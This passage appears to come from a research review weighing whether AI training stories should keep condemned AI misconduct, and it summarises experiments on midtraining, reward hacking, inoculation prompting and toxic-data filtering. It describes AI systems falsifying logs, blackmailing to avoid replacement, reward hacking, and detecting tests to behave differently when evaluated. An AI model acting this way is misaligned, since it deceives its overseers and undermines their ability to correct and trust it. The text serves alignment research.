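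When the researchers told the model to act as the special entity, it made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model. They cautiously took this as a sign that a model can acquire good expectations about a character other than the AI assistant. But all the models in this experiment used filtered text, and filtering alone had already improved on the unfiltered model, so the stories may have contributed little. The experiment also didn't compare stories in which the good entity confronts a bad one with stories in which it doesn't.

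### The same documents in a larger model

Small models answering two-choice questions differ greatly from an assistant that reasons at length and uses tools. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a test on a model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model the company released in 2025. The researchers made three versions of a model that had finished ordinary pretraining. One trained on 230,000 of the good-AI documents from Tice and colleagues, about 340 million tokens. Another trained on the same quantity of bad-AI documents, and the third skipped this step.

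All three versions then went through supervised training and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not hide or amplify the effect of the documents. The versions did about equally well on tests of science and programming.

As expected, the version with good-AI documents did best on the questions from Tice and colleagues, followed by the version with no documents and then the version with bad-AI documents. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and all three versions chose the aligned action much more often than the small models had. The differences were smaller still on the textbook questions.

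In conversations, the versions no longer ranked in that order. OpenAI used seven tests, including tests of obedience to its published rules for its models, deception in real ChatGPT conversations, and willingness to remove safety checks or to blackmail. The good-AI and bad-AI versions had similar scores on five. The good-AI version did better on blackmail, and the bad-AI version did better on a benchmark of difficult trade-offs in fields such as health, law and engineering, which rewards concern for people's long-term welfare and their freedom to decide.

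Both versions also did at least as well as the version without documents on all seven tests, and substantially better on the blackmail test and the trade-offs benchmark. Documents about AIs behaving badly thus appear to have improved behaviour in some conversations, or at least not to have harmed it.

The remaining tests gave the models tasks to carry out. Some measured whether the models secretly broke rules, and others used programming problems that a model could pass only by cheating. The three versions' average scores across these tests did not differ significantly. The good-AI version had the best score on a test of falsifying logs and the worst on a test of checking long documents. With this many tests, some differences in both directions are expected.

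OpenAI's researchers have no firm explanation for why the bad-AI documents did well. They hypothesize that documents about AI conduct, whether good or bad, make alignment failures more prominent in what the model takes into account, and that the model may then learn good behaviour more efficiently from reinforcement learning. If so, it could matter more that stories raise questions about right and wrong conduct by an AI than that every AI in them acts rightly. This would favour screening stories leniently and not filling the set with stories in which nothing is at stake.

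The hypothesis leaves unclear what the model was learning about good conduct during reinforcement learning, and why salience would have helped. That stage rewarded correct answers and working code and contained no safety training, yet scores on nearly all the conversational tests improved. In a normal pipeline, which includes safety training, the documents might help more than they did here, or the safety training might make them unnecessary.

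The researchers also raise the possibility that the documents taught the models to recognize tests. The bad-AI documents seem well suited to teaching this, because Nysa and the AI in the textbook chapter both know they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour accordingly. A model that learned to do the same could score well in a laboratory and behave differently elsewhere, so a good score after training on such documents is ambiguous in a way that a bad score would not be. The researchers did not measure whether their models recognized the tests.

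Even so, the experiment weakens the case against keeping condemned misconduct. The bad-AI version was trained on 340 million tokens in which AIs do wrong, often for reasons presented as excusable, with no good-AI documents to balance them. Stories that passed a lenient screen would contain much less misconduct, all of it condemned, among many examples of good behaviour. If the bad-AI documents did no visible damage outside questions close to their content, the milder stories probably would not either. This holds only for a model with similar later training. In the small models, bad-AI documents in midtraining still raised misaligned choices by ten points after post-training, though only on the kind of question that also showed a gap in the larger model.

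If the effects of good-AI documents fade on realistic tests, the developer also gains little from careful screening, whichever rule it adopts. OpenAI warns against drawing such a broad conclusion from one set of documents, and suggests that more text, different kinds of text or earlier training on it might work better.

### Stories written to match a constitution

Of the three sets of experiments, only Anthropic's showed stories clearly improving a large model's performance on realistic tests. Anthropic's experiments are also the least informative about misconduct in stories, because the researchers never deliberately included any.

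In their first experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about superintelligent AIs that behave in line with Claude's constitution. They then trained it on ordinary conversations to make it an assistant. They trained a comparison model on the conversations but not the stories. They tested both models in scenarios where the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less, although the stories were not about blackmail or meant to resemble the tests.

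Only 14 million tokens of Anthropic's stories were enough, while 880 million tokens of rewritten classics had little effect in Tice and colleagues' experiments. The large difference in model size may explain most of this. The stories also differ, since Anthropic's focus on a superintelligent AI and its principles, while the rewritten classics add a pleasant AI companion to another character's adventure.

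A second set of about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, was less dramatic. Many were only about a difficult conversation with a user. The narrator describes what the AI character feels and how it sets boundaries, keeps calm or deals with its own mistakes. Kutasov and colleagues mixed these stories with documents about the constitution. Compared with training on the documents alone, adding the stories reduced blackmail and other misconduct in the tests by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

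Training on a large set of constitution documents, with an emphasis on positive stories, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The documents accounted for a considerable part of this drop. In a related experiment, a mixture of more than 300 million tokens that included only some stories reduced the rate from over 60% to 25%. The six-point difference between the final rates can't be attributed to the stories, because both mixtures contained stories and may have differed in other ways.

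The researchers say they do not know what makes such stories work. They believe the attention to psychological health matters, but say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work just as well. They do not discuss whether the stories would work better or worse if another AI did wrong and the hero objected.

The stories may even contain such plots. The prompt for the 14 million tokens specifies an AI that embodies the constitution but does not restrict the other characters. A base model continuing this prompt could easily generate a story in which the superintelligent hero has a rival who lies or seizes power. Kutasov and colleagues do not say whether they applied the ban from Anthropic's document pipeline to these stories, or how often a secondary AI misbehaves in either set.

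The experiments show that a developer can get a large benefit from stories in which the main AI behaves well throughout. A strict screen would leave plenty of these, including stories in which the AI explains a refusal. A developer who chooses a strict screen for safety would not obviously lose the main advantage of training on stories, though the experiments cannot show whether it would lose a smaller one.

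The improvement lasted through further training. Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward harmless behaviour in several versions of a small Claude model, and the versions that had already trained on constitution documents kept their lead. The test did not examine stories separately. It also does not directly contradict OpenAI's result, because the reinforcement learning in OpenAI's experiment was unrelated to harmlessness. Expectations of good behaviour may last better when later training rewards that behaviour.

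The two companies' results do agree about blackmail. It was the only conversational test on which OpenAI's good-AI version beat the bad-AI version, and Anthropic reports its largest improvement there. Blackmail scenarios resemble the plots of many stories, in which an AI faces a threat to its existence and has a dramatic way out, so a model's expectations about fictional AIs may matter most in them. If so, these scenarios are useful for detecting harm from misconduct that the training stories condemn, but not for estimating how much harm it would cause in everyday use.

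### What each experiment varied

In each comparison below, the models differed in something other than condemned misconduct. The pairs that added good-AI documents to both filtered and unfiltered text are the closest to a test, because they vary how much of the text depicts bad AIs while keeping the good examples.

| Experiment | Difference between the models | Misconduct in the texts | Why it does not isolate condemned misconduct |
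|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues, filter alone | Nearly all web text about AI present or absent | Condemned, excused and incidental | The filter also removed neutral and favourable text |
| Tice and colleagues, bad-AI documents | Documents added or not, early or late | Some condemned, some excused | Nobody separated the two kinds |
| Tice and colleagues, good-AI documents with and without the filter | Web text about AI present or absent, good-AI documents always present | As in the filter experiment, plus occasional lapses by good AIs | The filter ignored how a text judges the act |
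| Tice and colleagues, fiction | Long stories or short, focused documents about good AIs | Amount unreported | Form, length and subject changed together |
| OpenAI, larger model | Good-AI documents, bad-AI documents or neither | Same documents as Tice and colleagues | No version combined good examples with condemned misconduct |
| Kutasov and colleagues, 14 million tokens | Stories added or not | Main AI behaves well, others' conduct unreported | No version varied the conduct of other AIs |
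| Kutasov and colleagues, 12,000 stories | Stories added to constitution documents or not | Main AI behaves well, others' conduct unreported | No version varied the conduct of other AIs |

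## Whether a model learns the misdeed or the condemnation

No experiment varies condemned misconduct alone, so the best argument for deleting it comes from how training works. A model learns a story by predicting each token from the text before it. It therefore learns to predict that the refrigeration AI will falsify the log before any objection appears in the text.

### The argument from the training objective

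Training usually aims to make the log-probability of the documents as high as possible. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, write this quantity as a sum. The log-probability of a document is the total of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it. In a story about misconduct, the tokens fall into three groups:

log P(story) = log P(setup) + log P(misdeed, given the setup) + log P(verdict, given the setup and the misdeed)

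The verdict appears only in the last term. Suppose a writer changes the ending of the vaccine story so that the manager promotes the refrigeration AI instead of taking it out of service. This changes the last term but not the middle term, which trains the model just as strongly to expect a falsified log in both versions.

An invented set of 100 stories puts numbers on this. All of them begin with the same words: the compressor has failed, the warehouse has warmed, and the AI can edit the log. In 30 stories the AI overwrites the log and the manager punishes it. In the other 70 it refuses the temptation and calls the manager. Let q be the probability that the model gives to the misdeed after this opening. The average log-probability of the AI's choice is then:

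0.3 log q + 0.7 log(1 − q)

This is highest when q is 0.3, where the gain from raising q on the 30 stories balances the loss on the 70. A model that fits the stories therefore assigns the misdeed a 30% probability. After a misdeed it predicts punishment, because punishment always followed in the stories. The table shows what a perfectly fitted model would predict if the developer changed the set of stories.

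| Stories in the set | Chance of a misdeed after the opening | Chance of punishment after a misdeed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 punished misdeeds, 70 refusals | 30% | 100% |
| 70 refusals | 0% | The stories do not teach it |
| 30 rewarded misdeeds, 70 refusals | 30% | 0% |
| 30 punished misdeeds, 2,970 refusals | 1% | 100% |

A strict screen deletes the 30 misdeeds and reduces the chance of a misdeed to zero, but it leaves no story showing what happens after a log is falsified. A lenient screen keeps punished misdeeds and deletes rewarded ones, although both raise the chance of a misdeed by the same amount. A developer who keeps the punished misdeeds must add 2,970 refusals to bring that chance down to 1%.

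The chance of a misdeed matters most when the model can act. An assistant with access to the warehouse's files falsifies the log as soon as it generates the command to do so, and predicting an angry manager afterward doesn't prevent that.

These figures are calculated as if the model learned from nothing else. A real model has also read vast amounts of other text, so deleting 30 stories would not bring its expectation of misconduct to zero, and keeping them would hardly raise it. The effect should still run in the same direction, which agrees with the rise in misaligned choices that Tice and colleagues found after late training on documents about AIs behaving badly, some of which condemned the act.

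### What the model can infer before the misdeed

The example also assumes that the 100 openings are identical, but real openings differ. Suppose that 40 of them introduce an AI that boasts of outwitting inspectors, the other 60 introduce a courteous one, and all 30 misdeeds occur in the stories about the boastful AI. A well-fitted model would predict a misdeed 75% of the time after a boastful opening and never after a courteous one. If post-training produces a courteous assistant, the 30 stories may do little harm to its behavior.

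The main reply to the token-by-token argument is that predicting a story well requires the model to work out who is in it, as Marks and colleagues argue, and also what sort of author is telling it. An author who condemns a lie at the end of a story often shows signs of disapproval from the start. The model can then learn to expect falsified logs in cautionary tales about arrogant machines, rather than from AIs in general.

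The reply has a weakness, because a model may mistake a task for the opening of a story, as Kutasov and colleagues believe Claude 4 models did in the blackmail tests. An assistant alone at night with a failed compressor and a log it can edit is in the kind of situation that opens a cautionary tale. If the model treats the situation as the start of such a tale, what it has learned about cautionary tales makes the misdeed more likely. Stories with a surprise villain are worse, because the writer has deliberately removed the signs that would distinguish the villain from an honest AI.

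A verdict can also indirectly affect how a model processes earlier text. The model uses the same parameters at every position, and at each token it computes an internal state that it can consult later. When it predicts the verdict badly, training corrects both the computation at the verdict and the earlier computations that fed into it. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) expresses the total adjustment as a sum, over every position i and every position j at or after i, of the effect of the computation at i on the error at j. The terms in which j comes after i train the model to prepare information before it needs it. In the vaccine story, they could train it to register, while it reads about the log, that people punish this kind of act.

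To find out how much these terms matter, Wu and colleagues trained models without them. On an artificial task that required preparation, an ordinary model had an error of 0.0074, while a model trained without the terms had an error of 1.26, no better than always answering zero. On natural language, the difference was small for models the size of GPT-2. Most of the information that helped such a model later was already useful for predicting the next word. The difference grew with model size and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters. *Internal Planning in Language Models*, from 2025, reports that the planning horizon depends on the task. On text generated from a formal grammar, the early states held little information about anything beyond the next few tokens, while on another task they were connected to tokens much further ahead.

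Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, tested something closer to a closing verdict. They trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on educational web pages, with a label either before or after each page's text. A score from 3 to 5 for educational quality made no real difference to the average result on nine general tests when it came before the text (46.6, against 46.7 for ordinary training). It raised the average to 47.1 when it came after the text, where the model had to predict it. Detailed labels for topic and format raised the average to 47.3 in either position. Labels in front still gave the greater benefit overall. With the best of them, a model needed only 60 billion tokens to match the results of 100 billion tokens of ordinary training, compared with 80 billion for the best labels at the end.

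The researchers also examined the models' internal states at the hundredth token of a document. A model trained with each page's web address at the end represented the text's writing style and quality better than an ordinary model did. Text at the end of a training document can therefore change how a model represents the text before it. However, the gains are small and concern the model's knowledge of documents rather than its conduct.

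If the original 100 stories have identical openings, 30% remains the best prediction, however reliably the model can classify the act as wrong. Neither the indirect influence nor the labels change this. The condemnation can make a difference only in situations unlike the stories, where the model's training could generalize in more than one way. There, an assistant that post-training has made conscientious might avoid the act because it has learned that conscientious characters condemn it. People who disagree about screening disagree largely about how often this happens, which can't be determined from the training objective alone.

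Story length matters too, because models train on sequences of limited length. Fan and colleagues used sequences of 4,096 tokens and attached the label to every piece of a longer document. A punishment at the end of a novel may fall in a different sequence from the crime, where it cannot influence, even indirectly, how the model processes the crime. Anthropic's 12,000 stories averaged about 2,500 tokens, so most would probably fit in one sequence, but the generated novels that Silverbook describes would not.

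### Verdicts that come first

A verdict does change the model's predictions when it comes before the misdeed. If a developer puts the word "bad" in front of the 30 stories with misdeeds and "good" in front of the 70 refusals, the model learns to predict a misdeed every time after "bad" and never after "good". The developer can then begin every prompt with "good". Without a label in the prompt, the ideal model still predicts a misdeed 30% of the time.

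Korbak and colleagues tested this method, known as conditional training, on models of 124 million parameters. In one task, they used an automatic classifier to score every sentence in 3.32 billion tokens of text for toxicity, then put a good or bad marker before each one. When they began generation with the good marker, the text had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for text from a model trained in the ordinary way.

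They also compared conditional training with filtering, which dropped the worst documents and repeated the rest to keep the amount of training equal. In three tasks (avoiding toxic language, personal information and badly formatted code), filtering was always best or second best at reducing unwanted text. But on the tasks about personal information and code, it reduced the models' general ability more than any other method. The comparison favours keeping bad text if the model is reliably warned before it appears.

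Markers before each sentence worked much better than a single marker before the document, so one disapproving remark on a story's first page may have little effect on a misdeed ten pages later. The method also worked better when the researchers used it throughout pretraining than when they added it for the last part, which is closer to introducing stories in midtraining.

Larger models have since been pretrained with descriptive labels, which speed up learning but don't mark conduct as good or bad. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open model, describes starting each training example with a short text that gives its type, language, domain and source. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) used artificial data to study how models trained with labels perform without them. Training with labels helped when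 the later prompt was long enough for the model to infer what the label would have been. A user's one-line request may be too short for an assistant to infer that it is in a "good" document.

Inoculation prompting applies a similar idea in fine-tuning. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 to answer mathematics questions in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally a model picks up both habits. When the researchers put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed it after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

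Their explanation fits the sum of log-probabilities that training maximizes. After an instruction to speak Spanish, a Spanish answer is already likely. Its log-probability is close to zero, the maximum, so changing the model's general habits would barely raise it. Without the instruction, a Spanish answer is unlikely, and the easiest way to make it more likely is to make the model speak Spanish in general.

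The method also worked on misconduct. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with hidden security flaws and on examples of cheating, which usually causes emergent misalignment. When the training examples included the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the models showed far less emergent misalignment in later tests without the prompt. Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt already accounts for the malice in the examples, so training on them is less likely to make the model malicious in general. A similarly worded control prompt that didn't mention flawed code did not help. Earlier research had found that training on the same flawed code caused less misalignment when the conversation included an educational reason for writing it, and Tan and colleagues think this worked in the same way.

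A story could do something comparable by introducing the refrigeration AI as a villain before it touches the log. One of the experiments by Tan and colleagues suggests that a name may be enough. They first taught a smaller model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals, then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals. The prompt "You are Bob" was about as effective as a direct instruction at preventing the Spanish from spreading, but "You are Alice" worked less well for the capitals. By analogy, a model might associate a forgery with an established villain more readily than with an unknown AI.

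The protection was incomplete. The models kept the narrow habit, such as writing flawed code, even without the prompt. They still gave misaligned answers in rare cases, and some prompts that only mentioned code security brought the broader misconduct back. All of these experiments used supervised training on conversations, so we can only guess how far the results apply to fiction in midtraining. An Anthropic study of the same technique also reports that models behaved better after training with instructions to misbehave, including when the training data showed cheating on programming tests.

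An instruction presents the act as expected, while a condemnation presents it as a violation. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, also from 2025, shows why this difference may matter. The paper describes a model that was rewarded for reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training while defeating the purpose of the task. Adding one line to the system prompt that presented the hacking as acceptable or desirable reduced the model's final misalignment by 75% to 90%, although the model still hacked more than 99% of the time.

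They hypothesize that the model had learned from pretraining that reward hacking goes together with other kinds of misalignment, so when it learned to hack, it took on the rest as well. On this account, permission to hack weakened that connection. If they are right, models do learn from text whether an act is considered wrong, which the reply to the token-by-token argument requires.

The result still poses a problem for a lenient screen. Stories that condemn forgery strengthen the connection between forgery and bad character. This helps as long as post-training selects a good character and never rewards forgery. But if a faulty reinforcement learning task does reward it, the connection may lead the model to pick up other bad habits too. A strict screen would not remove this danger, because ordinary web text already teaches the connection. Stories that approve of misconduct would not solve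 the problem either, because permission in this experiment did nothing to stop the act itself.

### Documents that deny the act or warn against it

Hu and colleagues trained models on two sets of documents about reward hacking. One set claimed that Claude always hacks when it can. The other, which they called anti-reward hacking, claimed that Claude never does, that Anthropic's training environments are secure, and that following the user's intent is the best way to earn reward. The experiment did not test condemnation, because the second set denies that Claude hacks instead of describing it hacking and condemning it.

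The researchers tested the models on office tasks that made cheating slightly tempting, such as writing a persuasive review of a phone from its specifications, where the model could exaggerate the phone's merits. In the largest model of one series, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on documents that claimed Claude hacks, and fell to 3.5% after training on documents that denied it. In a version of Claude Haiku, a smaller model, the rate rose from 4.1% to 7.2% with the first kind of document and fell to 2.9% with the second. Two models of other sizes did not fully follow this pattern.

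Both sets of documents used words about hacking and reward about equally often, so the models must have learned the claims about Claude in the documents, not just their subject. This counts against the simplest fear about condemned misconduct, that any mention of an act makes it more likely. It is less reassuring about a story in which an AI falsifies a log, because what seems to have mattered is whether the act occurs, and in such a story it does, as in the first set.

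Even the documents that denied hacking had a side effect. Hu and colleagues checked the models' private notes for reasoning about how to maximize reward. In the largest model, this rose from 0.5% to 2.2% after the denials, compared with 7.3% after the other documents. The researchers think this happened because some of the denials discussed maximizing reward to argue that obedience achieves it. A narrator who explains at length why forging the log was tempting, then rejects those reasons, might likewise teach the model to consider them.

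Most of these effects shrank with realistic post-training. The increases in deception and test tampering almost disappeared, and the remaining differences in reward hacking were small. But in a separate experiment, some of the influence came back when the researchers rewarded hacking. Models trained on the claims that Claude hacks had shown little reasoning about reward after supervised training, but they now reasoned about it considerably more than the other models. A developer who tests only the finished assistant could miss an expectation learned from such claims.

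Hu and colleagues did not include a third set of documents in which Claude sometimes hacks and the document condemns it. Such a set would have directly tested the main question about the lenient screen, at least for documents that make claims about a named assistant.

An informal research note from 2026 describes a small experiment on reward hacking, in this case passing programming tests without solving the problem. The researcher took documents about ways to do this and had a language model add warnings at the beginning and end that the contents were false. The researcher then trained some copies of the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B on the original documents and others on the documents with warnings. When asked about reward hacking in general, both groups mentioned the methods significantly more often than the unmodified model did, so the warnings had not prevented the models from learning the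 contents.

Both groups, and a third that had seen no documents, then went through reinforcement learning on 93 programming problems with faulty tests. The models trained on documents cheated more than the third group, and the rate varied between runs. But they mostly used a simpler method that they had not learned from the documents. The third group spent much of its training learning to keep answers short and in the right format, so it had less opportunity to discover how to cheat.

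Each group had two runs, which differed only in their random starting conditions. Before reinforcement learning, the researcher scored each model for misaligned behaviour, averaging over several tests. The unmodified model scored 0.023. The two models trained on the original documents scored 0.062 and 0.142, and the two trained on documents with warnings scored 0.147 and 0.073. The difference between two runs on the same documents was several times larger than the difference between the groups' averages, so the experiment is too small to show whether the warnings helped, harmed or did nothing.

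The paper also tested a statement that something is false, not a statement that it is wrong. Other research has studied how models treat denials in training documents, and the paper's result could look different beside larger experiments. Still, it gives developers a reason not to rely on general notices, such as a sentence before and after every story explaining that good AIs do not behave this way. Fiction already implies that its events never happened, and models learn from it anyway. Disapproval is more likely to affect what the model learns from the misdeed if the writer builds it into the scenes that lead up to the act, where the model can use it to predict what this particular AI will do.

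## What a model may fail to learn from stories without wrongdoing

If condemning misconduct in a story does little to make a model less likely to imitate it, a developer needs another reason to keep such stories. Supporters of the lenient screen argue that a model that never reads about misconduct may fail to recognize it, may not learn why an AI should refuse to do wrong, and may stop believing stories in which every AI is good.

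These reasons may count against removing misconduct, or only against removing conflict. A story contains conflict when somebody in it has a motive to do wrong, such as when an AI could hide a failure, a user asks for a lie, or a driver wants to sell spoiled vaccines. Removing all conflict would be a much larger loss than removing misconduct, because it would leave little besides stories about routine work, such as an AI planning the week's deliveries. A strict screen deletes a story only if an AI actually does wrong, so evidence that models benefit from reading about temptation is not evidence against a strict screen.

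### Recognizing misconduct

A model that has never read about forgery or deception may be bad at recognizing them. An AI that reviews other systems' work needs to suspect forgery when, for example, a temperature log and an electricity bill disagree, and it needs to notice when its own next step would deceive somebody. The evidence for this concern comes from research on toxic and dangerous text.

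In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on roughly 20 billion tokens of cleaned web text. To this they added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum whose content they treated as almost entirely toxic, in proportions from 0% to 25%, while keeping the amount of clean text constant.

They expected the toxic posts to help because of how models store concepts. A model represents many concepts as directions in its internal state, and since it has more concepts than dimensions, some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap, or entanglement, of concept i as:

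E(i) = the largest value of |v(i) · v(j)| over all other concepts j

Here v(i) is the concept's direction, scaled to length one. The measure is 0 if the direction is perpendicular to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. In a tiny network that had to fit twelve features into four dimensions, rare features were the most entangled, and their entanglement fell sharply as the researchers added more examples of those features. If toxicity is rare in the training text, its direction may overlap with those of harmless concepts, and suppressing toxicity would then damage those concepts too.

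Results from the larger models fitted this account. Simple classifiers applied to the internal states of the model trained with 25% toxic text were slightly but significantly better at telling toxic statements from harmless ones. The researchers then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts the internal state away from the toxic direction while the model writes. The table gives the average toxicity, from 0 to 100, of the models' continuations of prompts from one of the two test sets.

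| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Fine-tuning on example conversations | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The toxic posts improved every treated model, though they made the untreated one worse. The benefit was large for steering, but steering began to work less well again above about 10% toxic posts, and strong steering also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. For fine-tuning on example conversations, the benefit was under two points, so a developer who relies mainly on such fine-tuning would have gained almost nothing.

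*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing the choice between deleting wrongdoing and presenting it as wrong. The researchers rated web text for safety from 0 (harmless) to 5 and trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of it. After safety training, almost none of the models complied with harmful requests. To test whether this would last, the researchers fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which can weaken safety training even though the problems are harmless. They then counted how often each model complied with a harmful request.

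| Text used in pretraining | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Web text of every rating | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten versions of text rated 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals based on text rated 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons on why such requests are wrong | 20.0% |

The model trained on only the safest text did worse than the one trained on everything. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model never trained on unsafe patterns fails to learn how to respond to them. Lost factual knowledge might also explain the result. The filter removed all text rated even mildly unsafe, and the researchers warn that such a filter can deprive a model of a good deal of factual knowledge. A model with less general knowledge may also retain its safety training less well.

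The rewritten texts are the closest this research comes to stories that show misconduct and condemn it. One original, a web page about a postcard that shows a lynching, was rewritten as a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child and says that the people in it did something very hurtful. Adding texts of this kind lowered the success rate by about ten percentage points.

This supports keeping condemned wrongdoing, but only in the form the rewriting instructions required, with a warning or explanation before any sensitive idea and sentences that would each be safe if read alone. The story of the falsified log would fail both requirements, because nobody objects until the forgery is complete. The remaining improvement, nearly 14 points, came from refusals and moral lessons. In the refusals, a user asks for something harmful and the assistant declines, explains why and sometimes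 offers an alternative. A strict screen would keep all of these.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by five of the same researchers, varied the timing. The researchers trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens. One model received the rewritten texts and refusals from the beginning, two received only safe text for the first 20% or 60% of training before these were added, and a fourth received only safe text throughout. Straight after pretraining, the fourth model was the least safe when it generated text in the ordinary way, and the two with a delayed start were the safest.

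The researchers also trained classifiers on the models' internal states to separate safe text from harmful text. The earlier the added material appeared in a model's training, the better the classifiers worked, especially if the harmful passages carried a special warning token. But the models that distinguished harm most clearly did not behave best in ordinary generation. They behaved best only when text was generated with a modified procedure that considers several continuations at once and drops those after which the model predicts the warning token. Recognizing harm improved behavior when some part of the system acted on that recognition, and a story alone does not supply that mechanism.

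Sam and colleagues acknowledge that models that started training on the added material earlier also trained on more of it, so timing and quantity changed together. They point out that more of the material did not consistently make a model safer.

None of these experiments involved AI characters. They dealt with insults, weapons and fraud, which a user might request or a model might write, whereas the stories concern how an AI treats the people who oversee it. Li and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to other features that matter for alignment. The assistant in the vaccine warehouse also has to recognize that overwriting a number in a file would be dishonest, which requires more than a concept of dishonesty.

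Strictly screening the stories does not create the ignorance that these experiments studied, because the base model has already been trained on web text. In the corpus of Tice and colleagues, the documents their filter flagged as being about AI came to some 46 billion tokens, more than a thousand times as much text as Anthropic's set of 12,000 stories. Even if the developer deletes every misdeed from such a set, the model will still have learned from the web what a forged log is. Even the filtered model, which was trained on almost no text about AIs, made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered one.

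Tice and colleagues think their filtered model was probably ignorant of the considerations that arise when an AI is tempted to deceive. They attribute the greater success of the good-AI documents partly to the fact that these often show an AI considering a wrong act before rejecting it, and they compare this with the findings on toxic text. The comparison is loose, because Li and colleagues added toxic text itself, while most of the good-AI documents show an AI refusing to do wrong. Their explanation supports including stories in which an AI is tempted to do wrong, which a strict screen against misconduct would still allow.

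*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that removing misconduct from stories keeps a model ignorant of it. The paper argues that a model can generalize from safe text to unsafe behaviour, and tests this with models of 135 million parameters trained on statements about drugs. It classes a statement that a drug leads to heart failure as harmless because a patient may need to know about side effects, but the same fact could help someone who wants to cause heart failure. By analogy, a model that knows how logs work and why managers read them can work out how to forge one without reading a story about forgery. This weakens both the case for using a strict screen to keep models ignorant and the fear that the screen would leave them unable to understand a forgery.

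Knowing about misconduct can also help a model commit it. If the billing AI catches a forgery because the compressor drew no power, the story also shows what a better forger would have to change. Tice and colleagues warn that detailed discussion of how humans monitor a model's reasoning could help the model infer when they are watching. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which is mainly about dangerous technical knowledge, considers filtering before post-training the safer option while later safeguards remain unreliable. It suggests that its results probably extend to reducing stories about misaligned AIs and removing material about evaluations and monitoring, though it tested neither. A developer who keeps exposure plots could leave the method of detection vague and still show that the AI noticed and spoke up.

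### Learning why to refuse

A model could learn to avoid every wrong act in its training examples without learning what made them wrong, and it might then misbehave in situations unlike those examples. The best evidence for this is an experiment by Kutasov and colleagues. Training on transcripts of an AI declining to do wrong reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%, while training on transcripts with more ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%.

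The AI behaved acceptably in both sets of transcripts, because a judge had removed every response in which it chose the wrong option. The sets differed in how much attention the AI paid to that option. In many of the original responses, the AI ignored it. In one of the improved responses, an AI responsible for donor materials could alter performance figures in a comparison that it considers unfair. It observes that this would be falsifying records, decides to document the situation openly, and plans to object to the comparison through proper channels.

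The amount of data does not seem to explain the difference, since results were similar when the researchers cut each rechecked set to exactly 8,000 transcripts. Misconduct fell to about 1% when they increased the text with explicit reasoning from about 29 million to 85 million tokens. Selecting responses with the model that Anthropic used to score answers in reinforcement learning worked even worse than using the simple judge, perhaps because that model's scores were not a reliable measure of good behaviour in such situations.

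The added instructions, however, changed more than the reasoning. They also told the AI to be open about uncertainty, follow established rules and leave final decisions to humans, and any of these could have helped. "Reasoning" here means the explanation in the AI's visible answer, since the researchers had switched off its private reasoning. The transcripts were of an assistant at work, so the size of the effect in stories is unknown.

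For a developer choosing between screens, the most important feature of the experiment is that no AI in either set did the wrong thing. The whole improvement from 15% to 3% came from better refusals. A story in which someone refuses temptation can have the same effect, because it teaches the reader why forgery is wrong even though nobody forges anything.

A model may also be able to learn from stories in which someone other than the AI is tempted. In the dataset that Kutasov and colleagues found most efficient, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the AI gives careful advice. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as the 85 million tokens in which the AI itself faced temptation, and the resulting model did better on a broader test of its conduct. The researchers prefer this dataset because it resembles the tests much less, so what the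 model learns is more likely to carry over to new situations.

In a sample of its reasoning after this training, the model considers the scenario where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. It lists blackmail as its first option and works out what the threat would involve, then rejects it because it would violate privacy for the model's own gain and set a bad precedent for AIs under threat. The model could recognize and analyse blackmail even though the added training contained only advice to people, presumably because it had learned what blackmail is during general pretraining.

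Pressure towards misconduct may make a refusal more instructive. Kutasov and colleagues also tried an instruction telling the AI to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. On its own, the instruction made misconduct more common, but placing it before well-behaved responses during training reduced misconduct by more. This is probably because the instruction makes an honest answer less likely, so training has to change the model more to produce one. If this carries over to fiction, writers should give the refrigeration AI a good reason to falsify the log, such as a manager who has threatened to replace it after the next failure.

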